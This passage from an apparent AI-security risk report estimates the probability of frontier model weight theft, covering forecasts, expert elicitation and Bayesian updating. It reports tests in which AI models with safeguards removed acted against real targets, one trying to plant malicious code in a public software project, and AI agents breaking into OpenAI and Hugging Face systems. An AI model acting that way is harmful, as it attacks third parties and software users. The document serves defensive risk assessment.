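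The evidence for the larger reductions is thin. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) kept most of its ability when shrunk to about a sixteenth of its size. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was shrunk only about tenfold, although Brown and colleagues put much less effort into restoring it. The 100-fold figure relies partly on a 70-billion-parameter model that they did not fully test after shrinking it. They suspect that larger models are easier to shrink. However, shrinking a frontier model might remove its rarest skills, which could be the ones a thief wants.

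The calculation also begins after the attacker has broken in and found unencrypted weights, so it covers only the last step in the chain. It assumes that greater activity doesn't make an attacker more likely to be noticed, and it leaves out hardware protections and insiders who carry out a disk. In the earlier example, raising the probability of the last step from 20% to 100% would increase the chance of success per attempt from 2% to only 10%, because the attacker has a 10% chance of completing the first two steps.

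Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the developer stored that copy. The mark survived some further training, although they did not deliberately try to remove it. It could raise the detection probability d, since a developer that found a suspicious model could check whether it was stolen and from which site. It would not lower p, because the thief would still have a working copy.

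### How AI-assisted attackers change the rate

The theft rate depends on how many attempts attackers make and how often those attempts succeed, and AI can increase both. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that attackers with AI can work faster, target a wider range of weak points, and use fewer resources. OpenAI expects groups of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses faster than human teams can repair them.

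Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that some models can carry out parts of a real attack without step-by-step direction. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet, according to the blog post on Anthropic's risk report. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters switched off, took the other two.

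In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project to reach its users, although it picked the wrong project. RAND scores attacks through outside code at 1 for amateurs and 4 for OC3. An amateur with such a model could at least attempt a route that previously required far more skill. The models acted against real targets in ten of the 122 runs, but this figure doesn't measure how often they would get past a developer's defences. None of the reported actions was an attempt to steal weights.

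In July 2026, AI agents combined several weaknesses to get through OpenAI's research infrastructure and then break into Hugging Face's production systems, as Brockman describes.

In the running example, if AI tripled the five attempts a year and doubled each attempt's 2% chance of success, p would rise from 9.6% to 46%. If defenders also used AI and cut that chance to 1%, p would still rise to 14% because there would be fifteen attempts instead of five.

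AI won't help attackers equally with every step. If it raised the chance of getting into the network from 50% to 90%, and nothing else changed, the chance of success per attempt would rise only from 2% to 3.6%. A physical cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or an AI system carries out the attack. Controls that depend on staff noticing something odd may work less well, since an AI system can send convincing messages to every employee at once.

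The rate may also change within the period that p covers. If the theft rate λ rose steadily from 0.105 in January to 0.21 in December, its average for the year would be 0.158 and p would be 14.6% instead of 10%. Because the rate can change, an exercise from a year ago is weaker evidence about today's attackers than one from last month, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Developers can partly correct for this by testing their systems with their own best models. Because open models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, a developer's newest model gives some idea of what many attackers will soon have. AI testers are also cheap enough to use repeatedly. If a model failed to obtain the weights in 122 independent runs, the upper bound on its chance of success would be 2.4%, compared with 31% after eight human exercises that also failed. But runs of one model against one system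 are unlikely to be independent, because a model that lacks a technique an experienced spy would use may miss the same weakness every time.

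## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and how should they be asked?

Few people have published a probability of weight theft, and most of them answered a different question from the one a risk estimate needs. Their figures range from 1% to 50%. Much of that spread arises because the questions differ on who the thief is, which developers count, how long the period is, and whether the theft has to become public. An assessor has to convert any of these forecasts before using it as p.

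### The published forecasts

Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, including one that asked whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Dean reports a "strong consensus" that one would, and takes it as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states. In the scenario that Dean's forecast supports, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. This is only one possible scenario, so assessors can't use its date to estimate how likely a theft is by then.

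Most of the other figures come from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines probabilities that its members submit. On Manifold, members trade with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

The Metaculus question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) was about OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with researchers who applied for it. Another Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, is about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

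The Manifold market closest to the definition of theft used here is *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*. It resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. Two smaller markets are *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* and *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, which is about Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction model.

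| Source | Event | Date of the figure | People | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A leak or hack makes OPT-175B's weights public by 2023 | At closing, January 2023 | 57 | 1% |
| Metaculus | Confirmation before 2027 that the agents copied out any OpenAI weights | 9 September 2026 | 14 | 7% |
| Manifold | AlphaFold 3's weights leak by 31 January 2025 | 10 January 2025 | 6 | 11% |
| Manifold | One of four developers discloses a theft before 2027 | 9 May 2026 | 36 | 41% |
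| Manifold | An authoritative source blames a Russian actor for a theft before 2030 | 16 December 2025 | 3 | 50% |

The last figure is probably little more than a starting price, since only three people had traded. The AlphaFold figure is also hard to take seriously, because an 11% chance of a leak in three weeks, if it stayed constant, would amount to an 87% chance over a year.

More traders contributed to the 41% estimate, but a single bet of 78 units of play money had moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The trader was a bot that estimated the probability at 18%. Another bot estimated about 25%, because attackers would have to break in and take the weights rather than something else, and the developer would then have to announce the theft. Its explanation also cited Dean's scenario, which places the theft in 2027, as a reason that a theft in 2026 was less likely. This treats a date chosen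 for a story as independent evidence, so an assessor who averaged Dean's view with the bot's would count part of Dean's view twice.

None of the four developers appears to have disclosed such a theft by mid-November 2026. OPT-175B also did not leak before its question closed, although Meta's next restricted release, LLaMA, leaked two months later. One such result is weak evidence of who forecasts well. If one forecaster gave OPT-175B a 1% chance of leaking and another gave it 20%, they gave the actual outcome 99% and 80%, so the result favours the first forecaster by only 1.24 to one. It would take about 14 independent questions of this kind, all resolving to no, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to one.

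Other experts have judged developers' security without estimating the probability of theft. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts from government, industry and academia. Participants thought many developers' security was still closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding nationally sensitive technology. These views fit Dean's poll, but turning them into a probability would require an estimate of how often capable attackers try.

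### Converting a forecast into a theft probability

Dean's poll covered all frontier US developers over several years, whereas p covers one developer's model over a stated period, usually a year. Suppose that states alone gave each of five developers a 10% annual theft probability. About 4.7 years separate April 2025, when Dean published the forecast, from the start of 2030, which makes 23.5 lab-years. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

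1 − 0.9^23.5 ≈ 92%

With an annual probability of 5% per developer, it would be 70%. A security professional could therefore be nearly certain that a state will steal some frontier model before 2030 and still think theft from a given developer in a given year is unlikely.

Thefts may not be independent, however, because developers share suppliers and attract the same spies. In the extreme case, where every successful operation steals from all five developers at once, a 92% chance of at least one theft would mean an annual probability of about 41% for each developer. A given "at least one" forecast implies a higher p when thefts cluster more.

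Forecasts of disclosed thefts need a different conversion. If developers never announce a theft that did not happen, then:

P(disclosed theft) = P(theft) × P(disclosed in time, given a theft)

Suppose that a panel gives a 10% chance of a disclosed theft within a year, and that a theft has a 25% chance of becoming public by the deadline. The probability of theft is then 10% / 25%, or 40%. False alarms lower it a little. If a developer that had lost nothing had a 1% chance of announcing a theft by mistake, the probability of theft, T, would satisfy:

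10% = 25% × T + 1% × (1 − T)

This gives a T of 37.5%.

The 25% is invented, but delays in disclosure alone could make the real figure that low. If every theft eventually became public, after two years on average, the public would know of only 21% of a year's thefts by the end of that year. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting worried about how long companies take to detect break-ins and how often they rely on outsiders to tell them. A forecast with a deadline should therefore use a disclosure probability lower than the chance that a theft ever becomes public.

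Applying the same conversion to the 41% on Manifold gives an impossible result, since 41% divided by 25% is 164%. Anyone who accepts the 41% must believe that a theft would have at least a 41% chance of becoming public in time, because the probability of theft can't exceed 100%. The bot's 18% would imply a 72% probability of theft, which is possible but still very high.

Another check is to compare the market's 41% price with the record of zero known thefts. The market had 236 days left and covered four developers, or about 2.6 lab-years. If the 41% referred only to thefts in that time, it would imply 0.20 disclosed thefts per lab-year, which equals the 95% upper bound calculated earlier from an illustrative 15 lab-years without a publicly known theft. Some of the 41% could refer to earlier thefts, because the market counted any attack since it opened about two and a half years before, but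 the price still looks too high.

The 7% forecast about the Hugging Face incident needs a much higher disclosure probability, because investigators had already examined the agents' actions closely. If they had a 70% chance of confirming a real theft by the deadline, the probability that the agents took any weights would be 10%. This probability concerns one past event, so it can't serve as an annual rate. In a risk estimate for OpenAI, it would count toward the starting probability that somebody already holds a copy. Which weights were taken would also matter, since the question counts any OpenAI model, not just its best one.

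Several questions combine theft with leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* asks whether anyone will steal or leak such weights before 2030. It had only six forecasters in December 2024. The theft of an old or minor model could settle it, as could one researcher uploading a model that a developer had shared under restrictions. Either event would reveal little about the risk to the best model of a developer that shares its weights with nobody. RAND's one or two known leaks were by people with authorized access, as are the leaks in the OPT-175B and AlphaFold questions.

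Security targets can be converted as well. Suppose that a developer calls its security "state-proof" if a top-priority operation by a leading state would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The annual probability of theft by that state would be:

1 − √0.9 ≈ 5.1% at the stronger end

1 − √0.8 ≈ 10.6% at the weaker end

If three states each made such an effort independently, the annual probability would be between 15% and 28%. The target is still stricter than Dean's definition of robust security, which is a 95% chance of stopping an attempt lasting up to two months. If attackers made twelve independent two-month attempts over two years, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 46%. Both the 15–28% range and the 46% are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

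### Where experts disagree

RAND's experts disagreed most about spies and states, the attackers that contribute most to p at a well-defended developer. An average can hide such a disagreement. If half a panel puts the annual probability of theft by a state at 2% and the other half at 60%, the mean is 31%, which nobody on the panel believes. An assessor should report both groups' estimates and find out why they disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether spies can bribe a system administrator, or one group may have misunderstood which defences the question assumes.

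Some disagreement arises because small probabilities are hard to judge. Sella Nevo, a leader of RAND's work on weight security, argued in an interview that no head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they can each trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Even with 50 such employees, he pointed out, letting all of them read the weights would make the chance of a leak almost two-thirds.

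The arithmetic is correct if the employees act independently, but the result depends heavily on the 98% figure. With 99.5% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to 22%, and with 99.9% it falls to 5%. Few people can tell the difference between being 98% and 99.9% confident in a colleague. Nevo's example also has no time limit and assumes that everyone willing to steal the weights could do so. It is a strong argument for restricting access, but a panel should not use the two-thirds figure as an annual probability of theft.

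### Can people without classified knowledge answer?

Intelligence agencies may know of thefts, or ways to commit them, that nobody has made public. One could object that other experts are therefore only guessing. But an expert can allow for what may be secret. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that states are already good at stealing weights, which would make the annual theft probability 30%, and a 70% chance that they are not, which would make it 3%. The outsider's estimate should be:

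0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 3% = 11.1%

An official who knew how good states are at stealing model weights would say either 30% or 3%. The outsider's figure is less informative, but reasonable to use until the official speaks. The greater danger is that outsiders treat the lack of public cases as proof that states are not good at stealing weights, and answer 3%.

Officials don't always agree with each other either. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 87% of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Classified information may help little with that question, so the survey is weak evidence about espionage. It does show that long experience in government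 doesn't by itself produce agreement about AI risks.

Officials also lack some of the relevant knowledge. They may know how often a foreign service attempts such operations, but a developer's security staff know which machines hold the weights and who can reach them. The assessor should include both groups on a panel and ask each about the part it knows. Officials could estimate the number of serious attempts in a year, security staff could estimate the chance of stopping one, and the assessor could combine the two using the formula for repeated attempts.

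A panel can also test the objection by collecting estimates from people with and without security clearances before any discussion, then comparing the two groups. Similar answers would suggest that secret knowledge matters little for this question, or that the cleared members don't have the relevant secrets. If the cleared group's answers were much higher, the assessor would learn something important without seeing classified details. However, officials may need permission to give even a number, and the rest of the panel could not check their reasons.

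### How to run an elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. It starts with a question that everyone will understand the same way. For weight theft, the assessor might ask, "What is the probability that, during 2027, an unauthorised party obtains a complete and usable copy of the weights of this developer's most capable model, whether or not anyone finds out?"

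The instructions should also define theft for the panel. The definition should include theft by an employee and exclude distillation, and the panel should be told that it will consider separately the case of a model copying itself out. The instructions should describe the developer's defences and specify whether the panel should assume that these stay the same all year. They should also specify whether the question covers the old model or the new one if the developer launches a better model partway through the year.

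The Manifold market on Russia is a useful example of how to word a question, although its price is not informative. The stolen model must have been trained with more than 10^26 calculations and come from a company with annual revenue above $500 million. A partly trained model counts if its training was at least 70% complete, but code and training data alone do not. The rules also list which governments, security companies and news organisations can establish that a Russian actor was responsible. That precision suits a public bet, but a question used for a risk estimate should not require anyone to identify the thief, because a theft can cause harm even if nobody ever finds out who did it.

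Nobody can reliably check later whether a secret theft happened. Besides asking how likely a theft is, the assessor should therefore ask how likely a theft would be to become public by a given date, and how likely the public is to learn of a theft by then. The third answer can be scored, and comparing all three exposes inconsistencies. If an expert answers 10%, 30% and 8%, the first two answers imply a 3% chance of a publicly known theft, which conflicts with the third. The facilitator can point this out and let the expert decide which answer to change.

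Separate questions for different attackers prevent experts from answering with only one type in mind. A panel might estimate 8% for states, 1.5% for criminal groups and 0.8% for employees acting alone. If these are independent, the total is:

1 − 0.92 × 0.985 × 0.992 ≈ 10.1%

Experts should estimate the probability of theft by each kind of attacker, and also estimate the total directly. Asking for both reveals inconsistent answers, such as 8% for states but 5% for all attackers, which a single question would hide. The separate estimates let the assessor use a different R_stolen for each kind of attacker.

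For rare events, it can help to ask about frequencies, such as "Out of 1,000 similar developers, how many would this happen to within a year?" The difference between 2% and 0.1% is easier to see as the difference between 20 developers and one.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), developed by researchers in Australia, is one established way to collect experts' estimates. Experts first study the evidence and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Asking for the extremes first discourages them from settling on a favourite number and adding a narrow range around it. Collecting answers privately keeps a senior panel member from influencing the others before they have thought about the question.

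The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the panel discusses the differences. One expert might know that the developer rents computers from a company with poor security, while another might have assumed that the developer owns all its computers. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, so the facilitator should not press for agreement. Afterwards, the experts privately revise their estimates, and the assessor combines the revised estimates mathematically.

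Eliciting estimates from experts and forecasters need not take long. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a structured three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. The organisers counted a project as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. The central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. A workshop on weight theft could easily produce an interval as wide, and that width would fairly reflect the evidence.

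### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Some experts are better than others at judging how much they know. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" measures this with calibration questions, which are questions whose answers the experts don't know but the assessor does, or soon will. Experts answer each question with three values, chosen so that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

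If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the four ranges that these values create. Call these expected shares p_i, not to be confused with the theft probability p, and call the actual shares s_i. The mismatch is:

I = sum of s_i × ln(s_i / p_i)

For N questions, the assessor calculates 2 × N × I and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical reference for such differences. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The next table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

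| | Below the lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest value | Mismatch (I) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

Expert B was badly overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine out of ten.

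An expert could score well on calibration by always giving enormous ranges, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher the more concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a chosen cut-off. Even if B's answers were twice as informative as A's, B would have less than 1% of the combined weight.

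Cooke's method works with quantities, so the assessor would ask experts how many thefts they expect in 1,000 comparable lab-years, rather than the probability of a single yes-or-no event. The method then combines the experts' probability distributions in a weighted average, which preserves their uncertainty instead of reducing it to a single number.

Good calibration questions are hard to find for weight theft. They should be close to the subject and have clear answers that the experts don't already know. The length of the SolarWinds attack would be a poor choice because it depends on when the attack is taken to have started. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, but counting from the first compromised updates gives about nine. It might be better to ask experts how long intruders typically went unnoticed in an unpublished set of incident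 reports, or how many steps of a simulated theft a developer's last red team completed.

Even good calibration questions mostly cover ordinary break-ins and exercises. An expert who judges those well may still misjudge a secret operation by a leading state, and there are no known thefts of model weights from closed deployments to check such judgments against. Performance weights should therefore be trusted more for estimates about criminal attackers than for estimates about states. With only a few calibration questions, the performance weights can also be largely due to luck, so the assessor should report the equally weighted result as well.

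### Combining the answers

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts give annual theft probabilities of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.8%. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 6.2%.

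The median ignores how far the highest estimate is from the others. That is useful if the 40% comes from a misunderstanding, but harmful if it comes from someone who knows about a serious weakness. The OPT-175B forecasts were skewed in the same way, with a median of 1% and a mean of 3.4%, because some of the 57 forecasters gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

The mean has a practical advantage for the weighted sum of risks. If R_closed and R_stolen are fixed, total risk is linear in p, so averaging the experts' probabilities first gives the same answer as calculating the total for each expert and averaging the results. An assessor who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 11.8%, even though four of them gave a lower figure.

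## How is the evidence merged, and how far does the theft figure move the total?

The weighted sum needs a single theft probability, but the evidence consists of expert estimates, a record with no known thefts, and tests of particular defences. Bayesian updating can combine them. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the theft rate, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed record at each possible rate. Rescaling the result to total 100% gives a new distribution, called the posterior.

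The upper bound calculated earlier is not a best estimate, and dividing thefts by lab-years gives zero, which is implausibly low. Semkow (2023) studied the same problem in health physics, where detectors often count no events, and found no acceptable solution in classical statistics.

The example below follows one estimate from the experts' answers to the total risk. All its inputs are invented.

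### Turning expert judgement into a prior

Suppose that a panel expects 0.15 thefts per lab-year, with a 90% interval from about 0.02 to 0.39. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for each input, then fit a distribution to the answers. For a theft rate, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a long upper tail. Its density is proportional to:

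λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ)

Here a is the shape and b is the rate parameter (not the theft rate), and the mean is a / b. Values of a = 1.5 and b = 10 match the panel's mean and interval. This prior carries about as much information as observing 1.5 thefts in 10 lab-years.

The assessor can check the shape by asking the panel how its estimate would change if it learnt tomorrow of one more theft. In this model, a theft adds 1 to the shape, so the mean should rise from 0.15 to 2.5 / 10, or 0.25. If the experts would move only to 0.16, they are much surer of their estimate than the distribution implies, and the distribution needs a larger shape.

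### Adding the clean record

At a theft rate of λ, the chance of no publicly known thefts in 15 lab-years is exp(−15dλ). With a detection probability d of 0.3, the update is:

prior: λ^0.5 × exp(−10λ)

record: exp(−4.5λ)

posterior: λ^0.5 × exp(−14.5λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with the same shape and a rate parameter of 14.5. Its mean is 1.5 / 14.5, or 0.103 thefts a year. To find the probability of at least one theft next year, the assessor averages 1 − exp(−λ) over the whole posterior, which gives:

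p = 1 − (b / (b + 1))^a = 1 − (14.5 / 15.5)^1.5 ≈ 9.5%

Using only the mean rate would give 9.8%. That is slightly too high, because the annual probability rises more slowly than the rate.

| Record used | Rate parameter | Mean thefts per year | Theft probability next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (experts only) | 10 | 0.150 | 13.3% |
| 15 clean lab-years, d = 0.1 | 11.5 | 0.130 | 11.8% |
| 15 clean lab-years, d = 0.3 | 14.5 | 0.103 | 9.5% |
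| 15 clean lab-years, d = 1 | 25 | 0.060 | 5.7% |

If the assessor doesn't know d, averaging the last three figures would give 9.0%, which is too low. A clean record is more likely when detection is poor, so it is also evidence that d is low. If d were equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 1 beforehand, the probabilities of those values after the update would be 50%, 35% and 15%, and p would be 10.0%.

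With d at 0.3, the posterior also implies a 56% chance that at least one of the five developers has already had weights stolen without the public finding out, and an 18% chance for any one developer. An assessor who finds these figures implausible should revisit the prior or d, because the 9.5% estimate comes from the same assumptions.

One known theft would raise the shape parameter to 2.5 and p to 15.4%, so it matters which events are counted. Counting the Fireworks AI breach, which was not a theft of frontier weights, would exaggerate its importance unless the years in which similar hosting companies had no breach were counted too. If there were 30 such company-years, the rate parameter would be 23.5 and p would be 9.9%, barely above the current 9.5%.

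The count also needs a date. Greig reports that the software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, heard about the incident on 2 November but did not learn until 6 November that the attackers might have accessed customer data. An assessor who asked Notion on 3 November would have got a more reassuring answer than one who asked a week later.

### How much the prior matters

With so little data, a different prior can change the result as much as a different d. Atwood (2014) reviews methods for estimating the failure rate of equipment that has never failed. One uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no other information. For a theft rate, this prior is a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter of 0. Another uses a prior that keeps an expert's mean but assumes as little as possible about everything else. With a mean of 0.15, that gamma distribution has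 the same shape and a rate parameter of 3.33.

| Prior | p with d = 0.3 | p with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's mean and interval | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Panel's mean only | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Jeffreys, no expert judgement | 9.5% | 3.2% |

The two results of 9.5% agree by coincidence. The second row has the same prior mean as the first, but its prior is less certain, so the clean record lowers p much further. An assessor who asks the panel for a single number therefore has to assume the rest of the distribution, and that assumption can nearly halve p.

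### Double counting

The update assumes that the experts' estimate didn't already reflect the clean record. Security experts know that record, and many probably lowered their estimates because of it. If the panel had fully accounted for the record, the assessor should skip the update and use 13.3%. Counting the record twice would lower p to 9.5% and make the developer look safer without any new evidence. If the panel had accounted for half of the record, the rate parameter would be 12.25 and p would be 11.1%.

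The assessor can ask the experts about things on which the record provides little evidence, such as how many serious attempts a developer faces and how often similar attempts succeed against other well-guarded targets. The assessor can then build the prior from those answers and apply the record once. This is better than asking the experts to ignore the record, which is unlikely to work. Alternatively, the assessor can ask each expert what evidence they used and how their estimate would differ if the field had only one year of history instead of three.

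Subtracting the record from a prior can sometimes show that a panel's assumptions contradict each other. Removing 15 lab-years at d = 0.3 from the panel's prior leaves a rate parameter of 5.5 and a mean of 0.27 thefts a year, which is what the panel would have believed before seeing the record. Removing them at d = 1 would leave a rate parameter of −5, which is impossible because the parameter must be positive. A panel with this prior therefore can't have taken full account of the record while also believing that every theft becomes public.

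Other evidence can overlap in the same way. A panel that has read a developer's red-team report has already used it, so the assessor shouldn't adjust for that report again.

### Adjusting for one developer

The 9.5% applies to an average developer among the five. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) treats security controls as reducing either the frequency of an event or the size of the loss. In the weighted sum, a limit on outgoing data would lower the theft rate, while training that makes a model hard to misuse even after a theft would lower R_stolen. Counting one control in both places would overstate its benefit unless it lowers both.

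Multiplying the theft rate by a factor divides the rate parameter by the same factor. If a developer's defences halve the theft rate, the rate parameter becomes 29 and p falls to 5.0%. If weak defences double the theft rate, p rises to 17.6%. The factor should cover the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. A developer whose model attracts twice as many attempts, each a third as likely to succeed, has two-thirds of the average theft rate, which gives a p of 6.5%.

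Red-team results can help choose the factor. Suppose a developer's rate is equally likely to be 0.3 times or three times the average, so p is either 3.0% or 24.6%, and the average is 13.8%. In the earlier calculation, eight failed exercises were about five times as likely if each attempt had a 2% chance of success as if it had a 20% chance. If the same five-to-one odds favour the lower rate here, p falls to (5 × 3.0% + 24.6%) / 6, or 6.6%. The odds should be closer to even if the testers were much weaker than the likely thieves.

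The result also depends on what the panel's interval describes. If it describes uncertainty about a single rate shared by all developers, every developer's clean record is evidence about this developer, and all 15 lab-years count. If it describes differences between developers, only this developer's own three lab-years count, so the rate parameter is 10.9 and p is 12.3%. Atwood discusses hierarchical Bayesian methods, which use data from similar cases to an extent that depends on how much those cases vary. But with no known thefts at any developer, the data reveal little about that variation, so the result depends largely on what the assessor assumes about it.

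### Adjusting for a changing rate

A clean year in the past is weaker evidence about next year if attackers have improved since. Suppose that the theft rate doubles every year and that the panel's prior describes next year's rate. Last year's rate was then half of next year's, the year before had a quarter of it, and the year before that an eighth. Five developers over three years provide:

5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 4.4 lab-years

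of exposure at next year's rate, instead of 15. After multiplying by a d of 0.3, the assessor adds 1.3 to the rate parameter rather than 4.5, and p rises from 9.5% to 11.9%.

The assessor can also use a separate d for each year, since the public has had less time to learn of recent thefts. Recent years are the best guide to the future rate but have the lowest d, so years with no known thefts provide little reassurance, whether they are old or recent.

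### From theft probability to total risk

In the running example, R_closed is 0.1% and R_stolen is 1%. With p at 9.5%, the total is:

R = 0.1% + 0.095 × 0.9% ≈ 0.186%

If p were 5.7%, the total would be 0.151%, and if p were the panel's original 13.3%, it would be 0.220%. All these figures use full-year risks. With the timing correction, the first-year total would be 0.144% if p were 9.5%.

The total is linear in p, with a slope of R_stolen − R_closed, which is 0.9 percentage points here. Each additional percentage point of theft probability adds 0.009 percentage points of risk. Using a d of 1 instead of 0.3 changes p by 3.8 percentage points and the total by 0.034 percentage points.

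Whether that change matters depends on the limit. Murray and colleagues give an example from aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent continued safe flight to occur less than once per billion flight hours. For a model, setting the total equal to a chosen limit and solving for p gives the break-even theft probability:

p* = (limit − R_closed) / (R_stolen − R_closed)

If the limit is 0.3%, p* is 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%. All the estimates so far for an average developer are well below that, so the assessor can conclude that expected risk is within the limit without deciding which estimate is right. If the limit is 0.2%, p* is 11.1%. The panel's 13.3% is above that and the updated 9.5% is below it, so the conclusion depends on whether the panel had already taken the clean record into account. If the limit is 0.17%, p* is 7.8%, and the conclusion depends on d.

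Working backwards from p* is often easier than estimating p. An assessor may be unable to choose between 6% and 12% but still be confident that the probability is below 22%.

The break-even point moves if the developer must meet the limit with a given level of confidence. With d at 0.3, there is about a 6% chance that the true theft rate is high enough to put the annual probability above 22%, so the developer couldn't claim with 95% confidence to meet the 0.3% limit, even though the expected total meets it. With d at 1, the chance is 0.6%, so the developer could. Whoever sets a limit should therefore specify whether it applies to the expected risk or to a cautious estimate.

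### When theft supplies most of the risk

Let k be R_stolen / R_closed, the factor by which theft multiplies the risk. Harms that follow a theft make up more than half of the total when p × R_stolen exceeds (1 − p) × R_closed. Dividing both by R_closed gives pk > 1 − p, or:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

When k is 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so at a p of 9.5%, slightly more than half of the expected harm occurs in years with a theft. Some of that harm would have happened without a theft, so the risk that theft adds exceeds the risk without theft only when p is above 1 / (k − 1), which is 11.1% here.

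The next table shows the total for a range of theft probabilities and values of k, with R_closed fixed at 0.1%. The figures in brackets are the shares of expected harm that follow a theft.

| Theft probability | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.102% (4%) | 0.118% (17%) | 0.298% (67%) |
| 10% | 0.110% (18%) | 0.190% (53%) | 1.09% (92%) |
| 40% | 0.140% (57%) | 0.460% (87%) | 4.06% (99%) |

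Raising p from 2% to 40% increases the total by 37% when k is 2, nearly fourfold when k is 10, and almost fourteenfold when k is 100. An assessor who doesn't know k can't tell whether a disagreement about p is important.

With a limit of 0.3%, the theft figure can't change the conclusion when k is 2, because the risk would rise only to 0.2% even if theft were certain. When k is 100, p* is 2.0%, and few developers could show that their theft probability is lower than that. When k is 10, the conclusion could plausibly go either way, so p is worth estimating carefully.

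If the limit is m times R_closed, the break-even formula becomes:

p* = (m − 1) / (k − 1)

The theft figure can't push the total over the limit if k is below m. If m is below 1, the developer's own service already exceeds the limit, so the theft figure is irrelevant. The epidemic forecasts discussed earlier suggested that k for that harm is at most about 4 to 7 when measured by total risk. With m at 3, p* would be between 33% and 67%, so a p of 10% would be well below the threshold. But if the limit applies to the risk the model adds, the assessor has to subtract the baseline from all three risks, which can leave R_closed close to zero and make k very large. The theft figure may then account for nearly the whole result.

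### Why the expected total needs the mean

The total is linear in p, the annual theft probability, so the mean is the right summary of the posterior, as it was for the experts' answers. With d at 0.3, the posterior has a mean of 9.5% and a median of 7.8%. Using the median would lower the total from 0.186% to 0.171%.

The gap between the mean and the median grows when experts are very unsure. Suppose a panel's median is 2%, its 90% interval is 0.2% to 20%, and the logarithm of its estimate follows a bell curve. The mean is then about 5%. With R_closed at 0.1% and k at 100, using the median gives a total of 0.298%, just within the 0.3% limit, while using the mean gives about 0.6%. A developer could therefore choose the median in good faith and report only about half of the expected risk.

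A mean for one year is not enough to calculate the risk of theft over several years. Compounding 9.5% for five years gives 39.4%, but averaging over the posterior gives:

1 − (14.5 / 19.5)^1.5 ≈ 35.9%

The lower figure is correct if the rate is constant but unknown. A high rate would probably produce a theft early, and a low rate would stay low in every later year. Compounding a single average instead treats the rate as if it were drawn again each year from the whole range.

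### When the most dangerous models attract the most thieves

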